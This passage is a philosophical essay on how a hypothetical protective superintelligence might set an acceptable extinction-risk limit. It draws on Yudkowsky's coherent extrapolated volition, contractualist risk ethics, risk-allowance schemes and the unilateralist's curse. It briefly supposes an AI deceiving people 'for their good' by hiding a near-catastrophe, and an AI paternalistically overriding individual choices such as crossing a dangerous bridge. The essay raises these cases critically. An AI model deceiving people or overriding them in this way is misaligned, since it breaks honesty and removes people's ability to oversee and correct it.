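Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. A voter is in a similar position if she supports the test project because she has misread a risk of one in a billion as one in a trillion.

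Yudkowsky wants the AI to imagine people changed in four ways. They know more, which corrects mistakes like Fred's. They think faster, which also covers thinking better. They are more like the people they wish they were, so the AI leaves out motives they would disown. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, so the AI doesn't count the killing as part of his volition. Finally, the imagined people have "grown up farther together", arguing with and influencing one another instead of each deciding alone.

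The AI then acts only where it can predict the result and where people's wishes agree. It weighs how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expects better ones to replace them.

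- **Spread** is unpredictability. A person's limit might settle at one in a million or one in a billion, depending on which arguments she happens to hear first.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A man might refuse any risk from a virus laboratory and also be furious if he can't have the vaccine that only the laboratory can make.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

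Yudkowsky thinks people acting for a friend should hardly ever go more than a short distance beyond what the friend currently wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people are bad at predicting what someone else would want and too fond of running other people's lives. But Yudkowsky would let an AI go further. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murderer. Mill would let a man who has been warned about an unsafe bridge walk across it, but an AI built on Yudkowsky's principles might stop him.

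### Easier to prevent than to steer

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" It needs less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow set of futures than to steer it into one. Doubts about a prediction should also weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them destroying the cheesecake they have.

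Nick Bostrom, who discusses the proposal at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates it with food. People disagree about their favourite dishes but agree that dinner shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent poisoning and leave the cooking to them. He adds that people might want something close to a protective AI, a superintelligence that serves only as a safety net for catastrophes and otherwise leaves them to make their own mistakes.

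Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules. If every change needs broad agreement, people may find it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He decided that the rules might belong in a later arrangement that humanity chose for itself, and that the first version of the program should include them only if they didn't hinder such a replacement. A risk limit derived from the asymmetry therefore depends on a rule that Yudkowsky was no longer sure the first version should include.

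### Deriving a risk limit

The five voters from the democratic case show how the derivation could work. Their highest acceptable yearly risks were 10^−4, 10^−6, 10^−8, 10^−10 and zero. Suppose the AI extrapolates each of them, with these invented results:

- The first voter thought one in 10,000 a year was negligible. She learns that it gives humanity only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and moves to 10^−7.
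- The second owns shares in a virus laboratory and had talked himself into a loose limit. He would be ashamed of that if he saw it clearly, so he moves to 10^−8.
- The third and fourth keep their limits of 10^−8 and 10^−10.
- The fifth learns that a limit of zero would forbid helping someone across a road, and moves to 10^−10.

| Yearly risk | Voters who object after extrapolation |
|---|---|
| Above 10^−7 | 5 of 5 |
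| Above 10^−8, up to 10^−7 | 4 of 5 |
| Above 10^−10, up to 10^−8 | 2 of 5 |
| 10^−10 or below | none |

The voters now agree on much more than they did. All of them would forbid a risk above 10^−7, and all of them would allow one of 10^−10. The AI can act on both points, but the voters still disagree about all the levels in between.

To get a single number, the AI needs to know what share of people must object to block a risk. If that share is q, the limit is the highest risk to which fewer than q of the people object. If q is one half, the limit is 10^−8, the median. If q is two fifths, the limit is 10^−10. The asymmetry favours a small q, and so a strict limit, but Yudkowsky never says how small. He would also give strong objections more weight than mild ones, but he doesn't say how much more. Extrapolation removes some bad reasons for disagreeing, but as in an ordinary vote, somebody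 still has to decide how large a minority can block a risk.

### The verdict on the test project

The test project's one-in-a-billion risk falls in the disputed range, where two of the five voters object. A simple majority would allow the project, but under the asymmetry the AI should probably stop it, or at least delay it. Stopping one experiment rules out only a narrow set of futures, and if the benefit is spread evenly, each person loses about 12 cents. A mild wish for 12 cents wouldn't outweigh a strong, well-informed objection to risking everyone's lives.

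Better information could reverse that verdict. Someone who objected because "a chance of killing everyone" sounded like a real prospect might stop objecting once she learned that the experiment endangers her no more than five minutes of ordinary traffic risk. Others might object only because they resent the volunteers' profits, and might reject that motive on reflection. The verdict would also change if the experiment promised a working defence against asteroids, because people would then have a strong reason to want it.

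The asymmetry gives much less support to enforcing a strict limit everywhere. Searching laboratories and homes for secret versions of the test project would steer humanity into one narrow kind of future, and Yudkowsky's rule requires broad agreement for that. So there might be enough agreement for the AI to stop the project it knows about, but not enough for it to carry out these searches.

### Robots that guard life and ignore freedom

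Yudkowsky worried that an AI could protect people too well, as in *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots keep people alive and free from pain but disregard their liberty. He considers humanity's future lost in such a world. He thinks programmers could cause something similar by giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because people have hundreds of motives and an AI with only ten of them would override the rest. A protective AI whose only instruction was to keep extinction risk below some number would have the same fault. If it took the number from people's extrapolated volitions, their wish to be free would count along with their wish to live.

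Yudkowsky also guessed at what those volitions would choose. He hoped for background rules that worked like laws of nature, few enough for anyone to learn and predictable enough to plan around. The AI wouldn't manage the details of individual lives. A risk limit could be one of these rules, such as a rule that no engineered virus can survive outside a sealed site. That would be easier to live with than an AI that judged every experiment separately without giving reasons. But he left such rules out of the first program because they were only guesses about what people would want.

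A defender of individual consent might prefer an AI that extrapolates each person separately and gives everyone control over their own life. Yudkowsky thought humanity might end up with such a system, but he would start with a collective one because it can turn itself into an individual system, while the reverse isn't possible. Separate volitions would have no way to rewrite the rules for how individuals affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules right for all time on the first attempt.

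He also doubted that people would want a complete ban on affecting others without their consent. He had once supported a ban on "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but came to think it would destroy much of human life, including some of the good in it. If he is right, fully informed people wouldn't give everybody a veto over every risk, and would have to decide which risks to allow.

Letting humanity's extrapolated preferences set the limit leaves minorities exposed. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to take away the say of the other 20%. He refused to write a bill of rights into the first program because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong.

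The AI would set the risk limit for people only temporarily, by predicting what they would want. A person's present decisions already count for something in her extrapolated volition, and they count for more as she becomes better informed and less likely to regret them. Yudkowsky expects that people's direct votes could eventually replace the AI's prediction.

### When reflection doesn't produce agreement

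Yudkowsky has reason to expect some agreement, because many disputes come from factual errors, poor reasoning or motives that people would disown, and extrapolation is supposed to remove all three.

But two people who agree on every fact can still differ about how cautious to be. If, as the philosopher Lara Buchak argues, more than one attitude to risk is reasonable, the voters at 10^−8 and 10^−10 may both be reasoning well. Even one person may not have an exact limit. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some values may have no common measure and that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Someone might be sure that having her home searched is worth it to prevent a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction but not a one-in-a-trillion risk, and have no fixed view about the risks in between.

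The AI would also have to tell mistakes from attitudes. Suppose a woman refuses the test project. She may be overestimating a tiny probability, as people often do, or she may understand it perfectly and care very much about extinction. The AI will loosen the limit if it treats her refusal as a mistake and keep it strict if it treats her refusal as a value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even with a preference for simple explanations, an observer of someone's behaviour can't rule out absurd theories, such as that she is trying to get as little of what she wants as possible. Yudkowsky imagined that the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain, which would give it more evidence, but it would still need a rule for deciding which parts of her thinking were errors.

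More knowledge may also give people new wants without correcting the old ones. A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how an enormous computer simulation will end. It is hard to believe that the hunter-gatherer's ambition was a mistake and that he really wanted to answer the scientist's question. After centuries of reflection, people might likewise care far less about whether humanity survives. Yudkowsky's measure of distance gives some protection, since a change in preferences that nobody alive could understand should do little to loosen the limit.

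He returned to disagreement in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account last updated in August 2023. If people agree that they don't want to be destroyed but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If the calculation shows no agreement even about destruction, the programmers have probably defined volition badly. Not interfering works for pizza because each person can have a different one, but everyone on Earth has to share the same background risk.

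The same account gives an example that is more like setting the risk limit, in which the AI can bring only one kind of juice for two people. It should look for one that both like. If there is none, it should find one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, and toss a coin over whose favourite to bring. Few people would be happy to use a coin toss to choose between risk limits of 10^−8 and 10^−10.

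### A limit for the meantime

When predictions are too uncertain, Yudkowsky's AI should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't yet made, it should leave their options open.

A protective AI can't stay neutral in this way. If it shuts down, the volunteers run their experiment, and if it stays on, it needs a risk limit to decide whether to stop them.

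The advice to leave options open suggests a strict interim limit, because extinction, unlike delay, closes every option. But long delays also do permanent harm. If a medical experiment is banned, some of the people it would have saved die before the ban ends. If humanity needs 50 years to settle on a limit, the chance of dying out first is at most about 1 in 20,000 with an interim limit of one in a million a year, and 1 in 200 with an interim limit of one in 10,000 a year. Choosing between these interim limits requires deciding whether the extra safety is worth 50 years of banned experiments, which is the kind of question that extrapolation was supposed to answer.

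Yudkowsky's idea of "emergency first aid" helps a little. At first, the AI needs only a few measures that nearly any reasonable prediction of humanity's wishes would support, not the best possible answer. He thinks it could be enough for the AI to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposal. In the example of the five voters, this would justify an interim limit of 10^−7, since everyone wants at least that much protection. But the two strictest voters would meanwhile face up to 1,000 times the risk they accept.

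His later account widens the gap. On Arbital he describes coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident they can give it such a complicated goal, but he doesn't recommend it for the first one built. If human-level AI is 20 years away or less, he thinks it wiser to start with a more limited machine that does a relatively simple task to remove the immediate danger. A second AI would use extrapolation, once people were safe enough to take their time.

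A protective AI is meant for the dangerous period, so on this view it would have to start work before anyone could trust a limit extrapolated from humanity's preferences. Experts, voters or whoever built it would have to set its first limit.

### Nobody can check the answer

Suppose the AI announces that humanity, after full reflection, would choose a limit of three in a billion per year. People could ask for its reasoning, but they couldn't check the figure against what humanity would actually choose after centuries of thought. If most of them objected, the AI could reply that they would eventually agree. Yudkowsky himself says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested.

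One of Yudkowsky's safeguards is a last judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge can stop the AI but can't adjust it, because anyone who could adjust it would be taking control of the world. If the answer is no, the programmers might try another reasonable definition, but Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts in total, because someone who could choose among 16 outcomes would be picking a favourite.

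He is unsure how well this would work, because any future that contains real moral progress will horrify people today. Most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led to that. A last judge could reject a good future for equally bad reasons.

A judge comparing outcomes would also have trouble seeing the benefit of a stricter risk limit. If she compared a century under a limit of 10^−7 a year with one under 10^−9, she would see that the stricter limit closed more laboratories and led the AI to search more homes. She would almost never see a difference in whether humanity survived, since even the looser limit allows only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per century.

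Bostrom considers a similar preview, in which a separate AI forecasts the result and a reviewer can veto it a few times at most. He favours it on balance but sees a drawback. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both agree to be bound by humanity's extrapolated volition, since each expects it to support their own views. If they could preview the result, whoever it went against would have a reason to back out. The same might happen between people with strict and permissive views about risk. One version of the preview on Arbital keeps the result secret by putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge's answer is no.

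*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It proposes recording explicitly what people care about, so that others can audit the record, trace bad behaviour to its source and notice attempts at manipulation. A risk limit published with its reasons would meet that standard, but it would also include today's mistakes, which Yudkowsky wanted the AI to disregard.

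His other safeguard is that the program can replace itself. Its first job is to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. If humanity would rather vote on the risk limit, the AI should hand over the decision. Replacement corrects many errors, but only if the first version is good enough to recognise them. If it mistook caution for fear, it might choose a successor that made the same mistake.

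### Who designs the procedure

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference, and that different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different stable results. To limit the programmers' influence, he asks what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He would want them to consult everyone on Earth, with those people's errors corrected, and he concludes that he should do the same. The owner of a virus laboratory and an activist who wants it closed could each agree that the other should follow this advice.

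Even the decision to count everyone alive equally can be disputed. A commenter on Arbital points out that a rich person might want people weighted by their present influence, and that someone with many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the power of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. The commenter argues that equal weighting isn't the obvious choice if the purpose is to avoid a fight.

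The method the AI uses to combine people's wishes could matter even more. In one method, people bargain over the outcome, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without a deal, the expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted this objection, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. He added that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

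As a safeguard, the AI in his later account would also separately extrapolate the volitions of the people who contributed to the project, and let that group accept or reject the result of extrapolating all of humanity. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. This may prevent something terrible, but it gives the AI's funders a veto that the farmer in Bolivia doesn't have.

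### Doubts about using preferences at all

Some recent critics reject the search for what humanity really wants. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to imagine that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. It also questions whether people as far apart as religious fundamentalists and atheists would come to want the same things after enough rational argument.

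*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. Interaction with AI also helps create preferences. If a protective AI spent 30 years warning people about laboratories, they might come to want the strict limit it had predicted they would want, and it would be hard to tell whether the AI had discovered that preference or created it. Yudkowsky noticed a related problem in 2004. The AI predicts what people will value, but its own actions help determine that, and he hadn't worked out how to keep the calculation from looping forever.

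*Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal has no rule that takes priority over what people would want. If the AI concluded that idealised people would approve of a kind lie, it would lie. For example, a protective AI might hide how close a laboratory had come to killing people because it decided they would rather not know. *Position* proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes can't override, and that people can partly check today. These standards would improve any method of choosing a risk limit, since they would keep the AI from lying about the danger. But they wouldn't determine the limit, because an honest and accurate AI could enforce either 10^−7 or 10^−9.

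Other critics would stop looking for a single answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and expects many actors to pursue many goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A protective AI would then follow a limit that living people had actually agreed to, which brings back the problems of holding a world vote.

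Having many systems works well when each one mainly affects its own users, but it works badly for extinction risk, which everyone shares. If ten countries each ran a protective AI with a different limit, everyone would be exposed to whatever risk the most permissive one allowed.

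## When people may be exposed to a risk they have not agreed to

A bus driver can't ask every pedestrian on her route for consent, yet most people think it is acceptable for her to drive. Something other than consent must therefore justify the risk she imposes. If the same justification covers a small risk of extinction, a protective AI could allow some dangerous projects even though not everyone had agreed to them.

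### Why a risk needs a reason

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still put pedestrians at risk. It is hard to say what those pedestrians could complain about, since they were not harmed, especially if they never knew about the risk.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone takes away safe options. Suppose someone buries a landmine in a field that a farmer crosses every morning. Some of the routes the farmer could once take safely would now kill him, and he doesn't know which. Even if he never steps on the mine, he has lost some control over his own life.

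This explains why a risk needs a reason, but not how good the reason must be. A single mine somewhere in France leaves a French farmer almost all of their safe routes. The test project adds only a one-in-a-billion danger, but nobody can avoid it by staying on the road.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that expected-utility reasoning treats endangering a stranger like endangering yourself, so it misses the farmer's complaint.

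### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but he doesn't think the right is absolute, because people can exchange risks. A driver accepts some danger from other people's cars, and they accept some danger from hers. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The person needn't have agreed to the system, but a large benefit to somebody else isn't enough to justify the risk.

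Driving usually meets Hansson's criterion, because even people who never learn to drive rely on ambulances, buses and food deliveries. Residents of a village beside a motorway with no exit have a stronger complaint, and the criterion would support giving them a bus service or a safety barrier. A vaccine with rare fatal side effects meets the criterion if it lowers each child's own chance of dying. The case is harder if doctors vaccinate children mainly to protect old people, though the children may benefit from the same policy when they are old.

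If the test project's volunteers keep the whole $1 billion, a villager who shares the danger gets nothing, so the project fails. Almost any project would pass if its defenders could describe the system it belongs to broadly enough. The volunteers, for example, could say that their experiment is part of science, which has given the villager medicine and electricity. A protective AI could instead ask whether people would keep those benefits if it banned this kind of experiment. The villager would keep her medicine, so the volunteers would have to offer her something else.

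If they shared the benefit evenly, each person's 12 cents would outweigh the one-cent price of the risk. The project could then pass, if other groups could run similar projects on the same terms. Its risk could be as high as about 12 in a billion, as in the cost-benefit calculation.

### Judging each person's prospects beforehand

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two rules for deciding what is reasonable. The first is that only individuals' complaints count, so different people's complaints cannot be added together. The second is that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one person to spare ten million others a slight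 discomfort is therefore wrong, because death is a far greater burden than any one person's discomfort.

When an act only creates a risk, nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. Contractualists disagree about how to judge people's complaints against such an act. Ex ante contractualists judge them by each person's prospects before the act, while ex post contractualists judge them by the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer.

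Johann Frick defends the beforehand test with a case that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells in order to criticise it. A virus will kill a million children unless a government gives them one of three vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus.
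- The selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify.

Suppose full health is worth 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The chancy vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child on average, so every parent who cared only about their own child would choose it over the paralysing one. About 1,000 children would die, but the government could tell every family that it had done the best it could for their child given what it knew. If it had used the selective vaccine, it could not have said that to the families of the 1,000 children whom that vaccine was certain to fail.

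Rüger replies with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is weak, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are strong, and shots at them will disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. A bystander has to choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box or the strong ones. If she can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, then under contractualism she should save Zeta, because nobody else has nearly as strong a complaint.

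If the boxes are opaque, the beforehand test gives the opposite answer. Shooting at the weak box gives every hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, worth 9.62 on average, against 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so the bystander should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why hiding the hostages' identities should matter so much. With fewer than 20 strong boxes, the answer would change back, although nobody's injury would differ. He argues that Frick has indirectly made the number of people matter, when contractualism was supposed to stop many small harms from outweighing one large one.

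Frick admits that his test sometimes goes too far. In another of his cases, a mining company can either rescue Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money on cutting the risk of death for 100 future workers from 3% to 1% each. Rescuing Jones means two more expected deaths later, but none of the 100 has as strong a complaint as he does, so the company should rescue him. With 1,000 future workers, rescuing him would mean 20 more expected deaths, and Frick would let him die because of a separate principle about the total loss of life.

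The beforehand test allows driving, because each pedestrian's risk is small and the benefits of driving are large. Its verdict is harder to defend to the people who get hurt. Endörfer discusses the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Jeb and ten million others like him each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by aircraft debris. The airlines could pay $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or 50 cents to everyone in advance. Both offers have the same expected value, so the beforehand test gives Jeb no reason to prefer either. If the advance payment rises to a dollar, the test implies that he should prefer the dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost an arm, that he has already had his dollar.

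### Judging by the harm that somebody will suffer

The outcome test starts from the fact that somebody will almost certainly be in Jeb's position. About ten of the ten million people are expected to be hit, and the chance that nobody will be is only about 1 in 22,000. Whoever is hit has a complaint against losing an arm, and that complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who that person will be. Rüger reports that Scanlon originally took this approach and later changed his position, crediting Frick. Rüger and Endörfer still think contractualists should judge by outcomes, with some amendments.

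Under this test, people may fly over Jeb's farm if anyone hurt receives enough compensation afterwards. But if the debris kills him, nobody can compensate him, and losing a holiday flight is a much weaker complaint than losing a life. If deaths like his are nearly certain, the flights should stop.

Driving is also certain to kill people. Endörfer's main exception is for cases where a ban would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Ambulances may speed if this kills one person but saves two whom they would otherwise reach too late. The exception doesn't cover driving to the beach. The test also favours the paralysing vaccine over the chancy one, even though a million children would lose the use of a leg, because at least one child will almost certainly die from the chancy vaccine's failure.

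In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that many contractualist principles do in fact add up harms. Those that don't, she writes, "would rule out all action" if they covered ordinary risky conduct. Frick seems to add up harms when he appeals to the total loss of life in the mine. Endörfer accepts some of the strictness that Fried objects to, suggesting that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over homes and nobody should get a building permit if a worker is likely to die on the site.

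### When one accident would kill everybody

The outcome test is stricter about flying and driving, but more lenient about extinction. It counts a death in full only when somebody is nearly certain to die. Endörfer says this is roughly when each of n people faces a 1/n chance of death. This approximation works reasonably well when the risks are independent, though at exactly 1/n the chance of at least one death is only 63%.

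In the test project, each person's risk is about eight times 1/n, but a single accident would kill everyone, so the chance that anybody dies is only one in a billion. If each person faced the same risk independently, the chance of at least one death would be 99.97%. The outcome test would normally forbid a project that was almost certain to kill a few strangers, but it could allow a project that had the same expected number of deaths and might kill everybody. Kent's multiplication rested on the opposite assumption, that the gamble with everyone's life is at least as bad as the certain deaths.

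The beforehand test treats these two versions of the project alike, because each person's chance of death is the same. It would also allow far greater dangers. Suppose the volunteers keep the benefit, worth $100,000 to each of them, and a life is valued at $10 million. Because the AI cannot add up different people's complaints, it has to compare one volunteer's gain with one villager's danger. The volunteer's gain, minus the danger to herself, exceeds the villager's danger until the chance of extinction reaches about 1 in 200. At that level, the project causes 41 million expected deaths for a total benefit of $1 billion.

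A contractualist needn't accept this. Endörfer notes that people can reject some acts as unfair or as threats to their autonomy, even with compensation. His example is a rule that would let people aim a loaded revolver at a stranger's legs and pay for the injury. The villager could say that the volunteers are treating her life similarly. She could also object if they could get a similar benefit at lower risk. These are good objections, but they don't establish how small an extinction risk must be for them to stop applying.

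| Test | Ordinary driving | Chancy vaccine instead of the paralysing one | Test project, benefit shared evenly | Test project, volunteers keep the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson's criterion | allowed if non-drivers benefit too | allowed | allowed on equal terms for other groups | forbidden |
| Beforehand test | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed unless people reject it as unfair |
| Outcome test | mostly forbidden | forbidden | probably allowed | probably allowed unless people reject it as unfair |

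Hansson's criterion deals with the volunteers best of the three, because it depends on what the villager gets. But extinction makes a fair exchange of risks harder. A pedestrian endangered by a driver today may get a lift tomorrow, but after extinction nobody is left to benefit in turn or be compensated. People would have to receive their share of the benefit before or during the experiment.

The contractualist tests also cover only complaints that individuals could make. The end of humanity might be a loss beyond the deaths of the people alive at the time, particularly if future people count, but neither test includes that loss without another principle.

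### Sharing a total allowance

A project can be fair in itself and still use up risk that other people wanted to take. Suppose the world allows a total existential risk of one in a million per year. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that is about 1.2 × 10^−16 each, roughly an eighth of the strict limit that Kent derived from nuclear waste. Nobody could do anything noticeably risky with a share that small. The test project would need the shares of 8.2 million people, but it has only 10,000 volunteers, less than an eight-hundredth of that number.

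If people can't transfer their shares, the equal division favours those who want no dangerous projects. The shares go unused, so the actual risk stays far below the limit. People waiting for a cure that requires dangerous research do worst.

If people could give their shares away, the volunteers would need support from only one person in every thousand. The other 999 could leave their own shares unused but couldn't stop the volunteers. A large patients' association, or a government that persuaded its citizens to sign over their shares, could then run a project that most of the world opposed.

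People could also sell their shares, as companies in some countries buy and sell permits to pollute. The test project could pay up to about $122 for each share before the payments used up its $1 billion benefit. If enough similar projects competed for the whole allowance, everyone might get nearly $122 a year, which is about two months' income for somebody living on $2 a day. The standard price of a one-in-a-million risk of death is only $10 when a statistical life is valued at $10 million.

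This market would favour poor people only if they received the permits initially. If the AI gave the permits to existing laboratories according to how much risk they had created in the past, it would reward them for that risk with up to $1 trillion a year. Either way, the permits would end up with whoever could pay the most. A cosmetics company could outbid researchers working on a malaria vaccine, because people with malaria have little money. Rich opponents of risk could buy permits and leave them unused, but removing a thousandth of the allowance would cost about $1 billion.

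Selling a share also differs from selling a car because the seller is paid for a danger that falls on everybody, including a neighbour who refused to sell. A market can compensate people for the total risk, but none of them can opt out of it.

With case-by-case licences, the protective AI or a panel would examine each project and choose which to approve within the total. It could prefer the malaria vaccine, require safer methods and apply Hansson's criterion by refusing applicants who kept all the benefits. Licensing would suit projects whose value is public and hard to sell. It would also favour universities and companies that know how to write applications, and give whoever granted the licences a great deal of power. If the panel approved projects in the order they arrived, the allowance might be used up before the best one applied.

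Licences seem the best of these methods for extinction risk, because a year's allowance would cover only about 1,000 projects like this one, which is few enough to examine properly. A sensible system might also charge for each licence and divide the money equally among everyone on Earth, so people who share the danger get something even from projects that don't otherwise help them.

### The most optimistic group decides

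No allowance works if groups can decide for themselves whether their projects are safe enough. Even if they all want what is best for humanity, some will underestimate the danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that the group most likely to act is the one that most overestimates the project's value. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

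In their model, each group estimates a project's value with a random error. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of zero, so no group is biased. Suppose the project's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good. A group will wrongly think it worthwhile if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If any group can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one of N groups does so is 1 − 0.84^N.

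| Groups able to act alone | Chance that somebody runs the harmful project |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With 20 laboratories, the harmful project is almost certain to happen, even though each laboratory has a five-in-six chance of judging it correctly. A historical example is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

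Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is for the groups to share and discuss their evidence, which removes disagreements that come from missing information. Sharing may be too dangerous if the evidence includes instructions for making a virus, and people sometimes disagree even after they have heard everything.

A group could instead correct its own estimate. Before acting, it should imagine that every other group has looked at the project and decided against it, because its own decision makes the difference only in that situation. If it still thinks the project is worthwhile, it can go ahead. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally common, each of two groups should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four groups only if its estimate is above 1. But to make this correction, a group needs a good idea of how many other groups there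 are and how large everyone's errors tend to be.

The remaining remedy is to leave the decision to somebody else, such as a legal authority or a majority of the groups. A scientist who thinks the majority is wrong can keep arguing but shouldn't act alone. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought." In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the pause until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

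In the example with five groups, letting any one of them decide for all cuts the chance of running the harmful project from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts it to about 3%, because at least three groups would have to make the same mistake. The improvement is smaller if the groups all rely on the same faulty theory. A protective AI that decided every licence application would remove the curse, but it would be like one group deciding alone unless independent teams checked its estimates.

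Separate national licences wouldn't be enough. Bostrom and colleagues note that when each country follows its own laws, the country most favourable to a project is most likely to allow it. Researchers could move the test project there, and everyone else would still be in danger.

A vote among the groups able to run a project may not be fair either. Two of three laboratories might favour an experiment that nearly everyone else opposes, and groups that thought it too dangerous may never have built the equipment that would have given them a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention the case for including everyone affected but don't settle the question.

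If everyone affected had a veto, the curse would work in the opposite direction. Suppose a project's true value is +1 and any of five groups can block it. There is a 58% chance that at least one group will wrongly think the project harmful and block it. If 8.2 billion people each had a veto, somebody's mistake would stop almost any good project, even if nobody was selfish or holding out for money.

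Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their advice. Many people who acted against the views of their time were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that strong pressure to conform may also once have kept most people from acting at all, so that a bias towards acting alone did some good.

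The objection is persuasive for leaks and unpopular ideas, which societies can usually survive even when they turn out badly. It is much weaker for a project that could kill everyone. The historical record can't include a case in which a scientist acted alone and ended the world, because no one would have survived to record it.

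## Whether to maximise expected value or to be risk-averse

Even a licensing panel that everyone obeyed, and whose estimates were always right, would have to decide how averse to risk to be. Suppose it can approve only one of two projects. The first brings a modest benefit for certain, while the second is better on average but has a small chance of ending in disaster. A panel that maximises expected value would approve the second, but a risk-averse panel might reject it.

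### Two kinds of caution

A person who prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £300 gives up £50 on average. She may need the first £100 more than the next £200. If so, she is still maximising expected value, provided that value means how much the money benefits her. The curvature in Jones's models represents this kind of caution.

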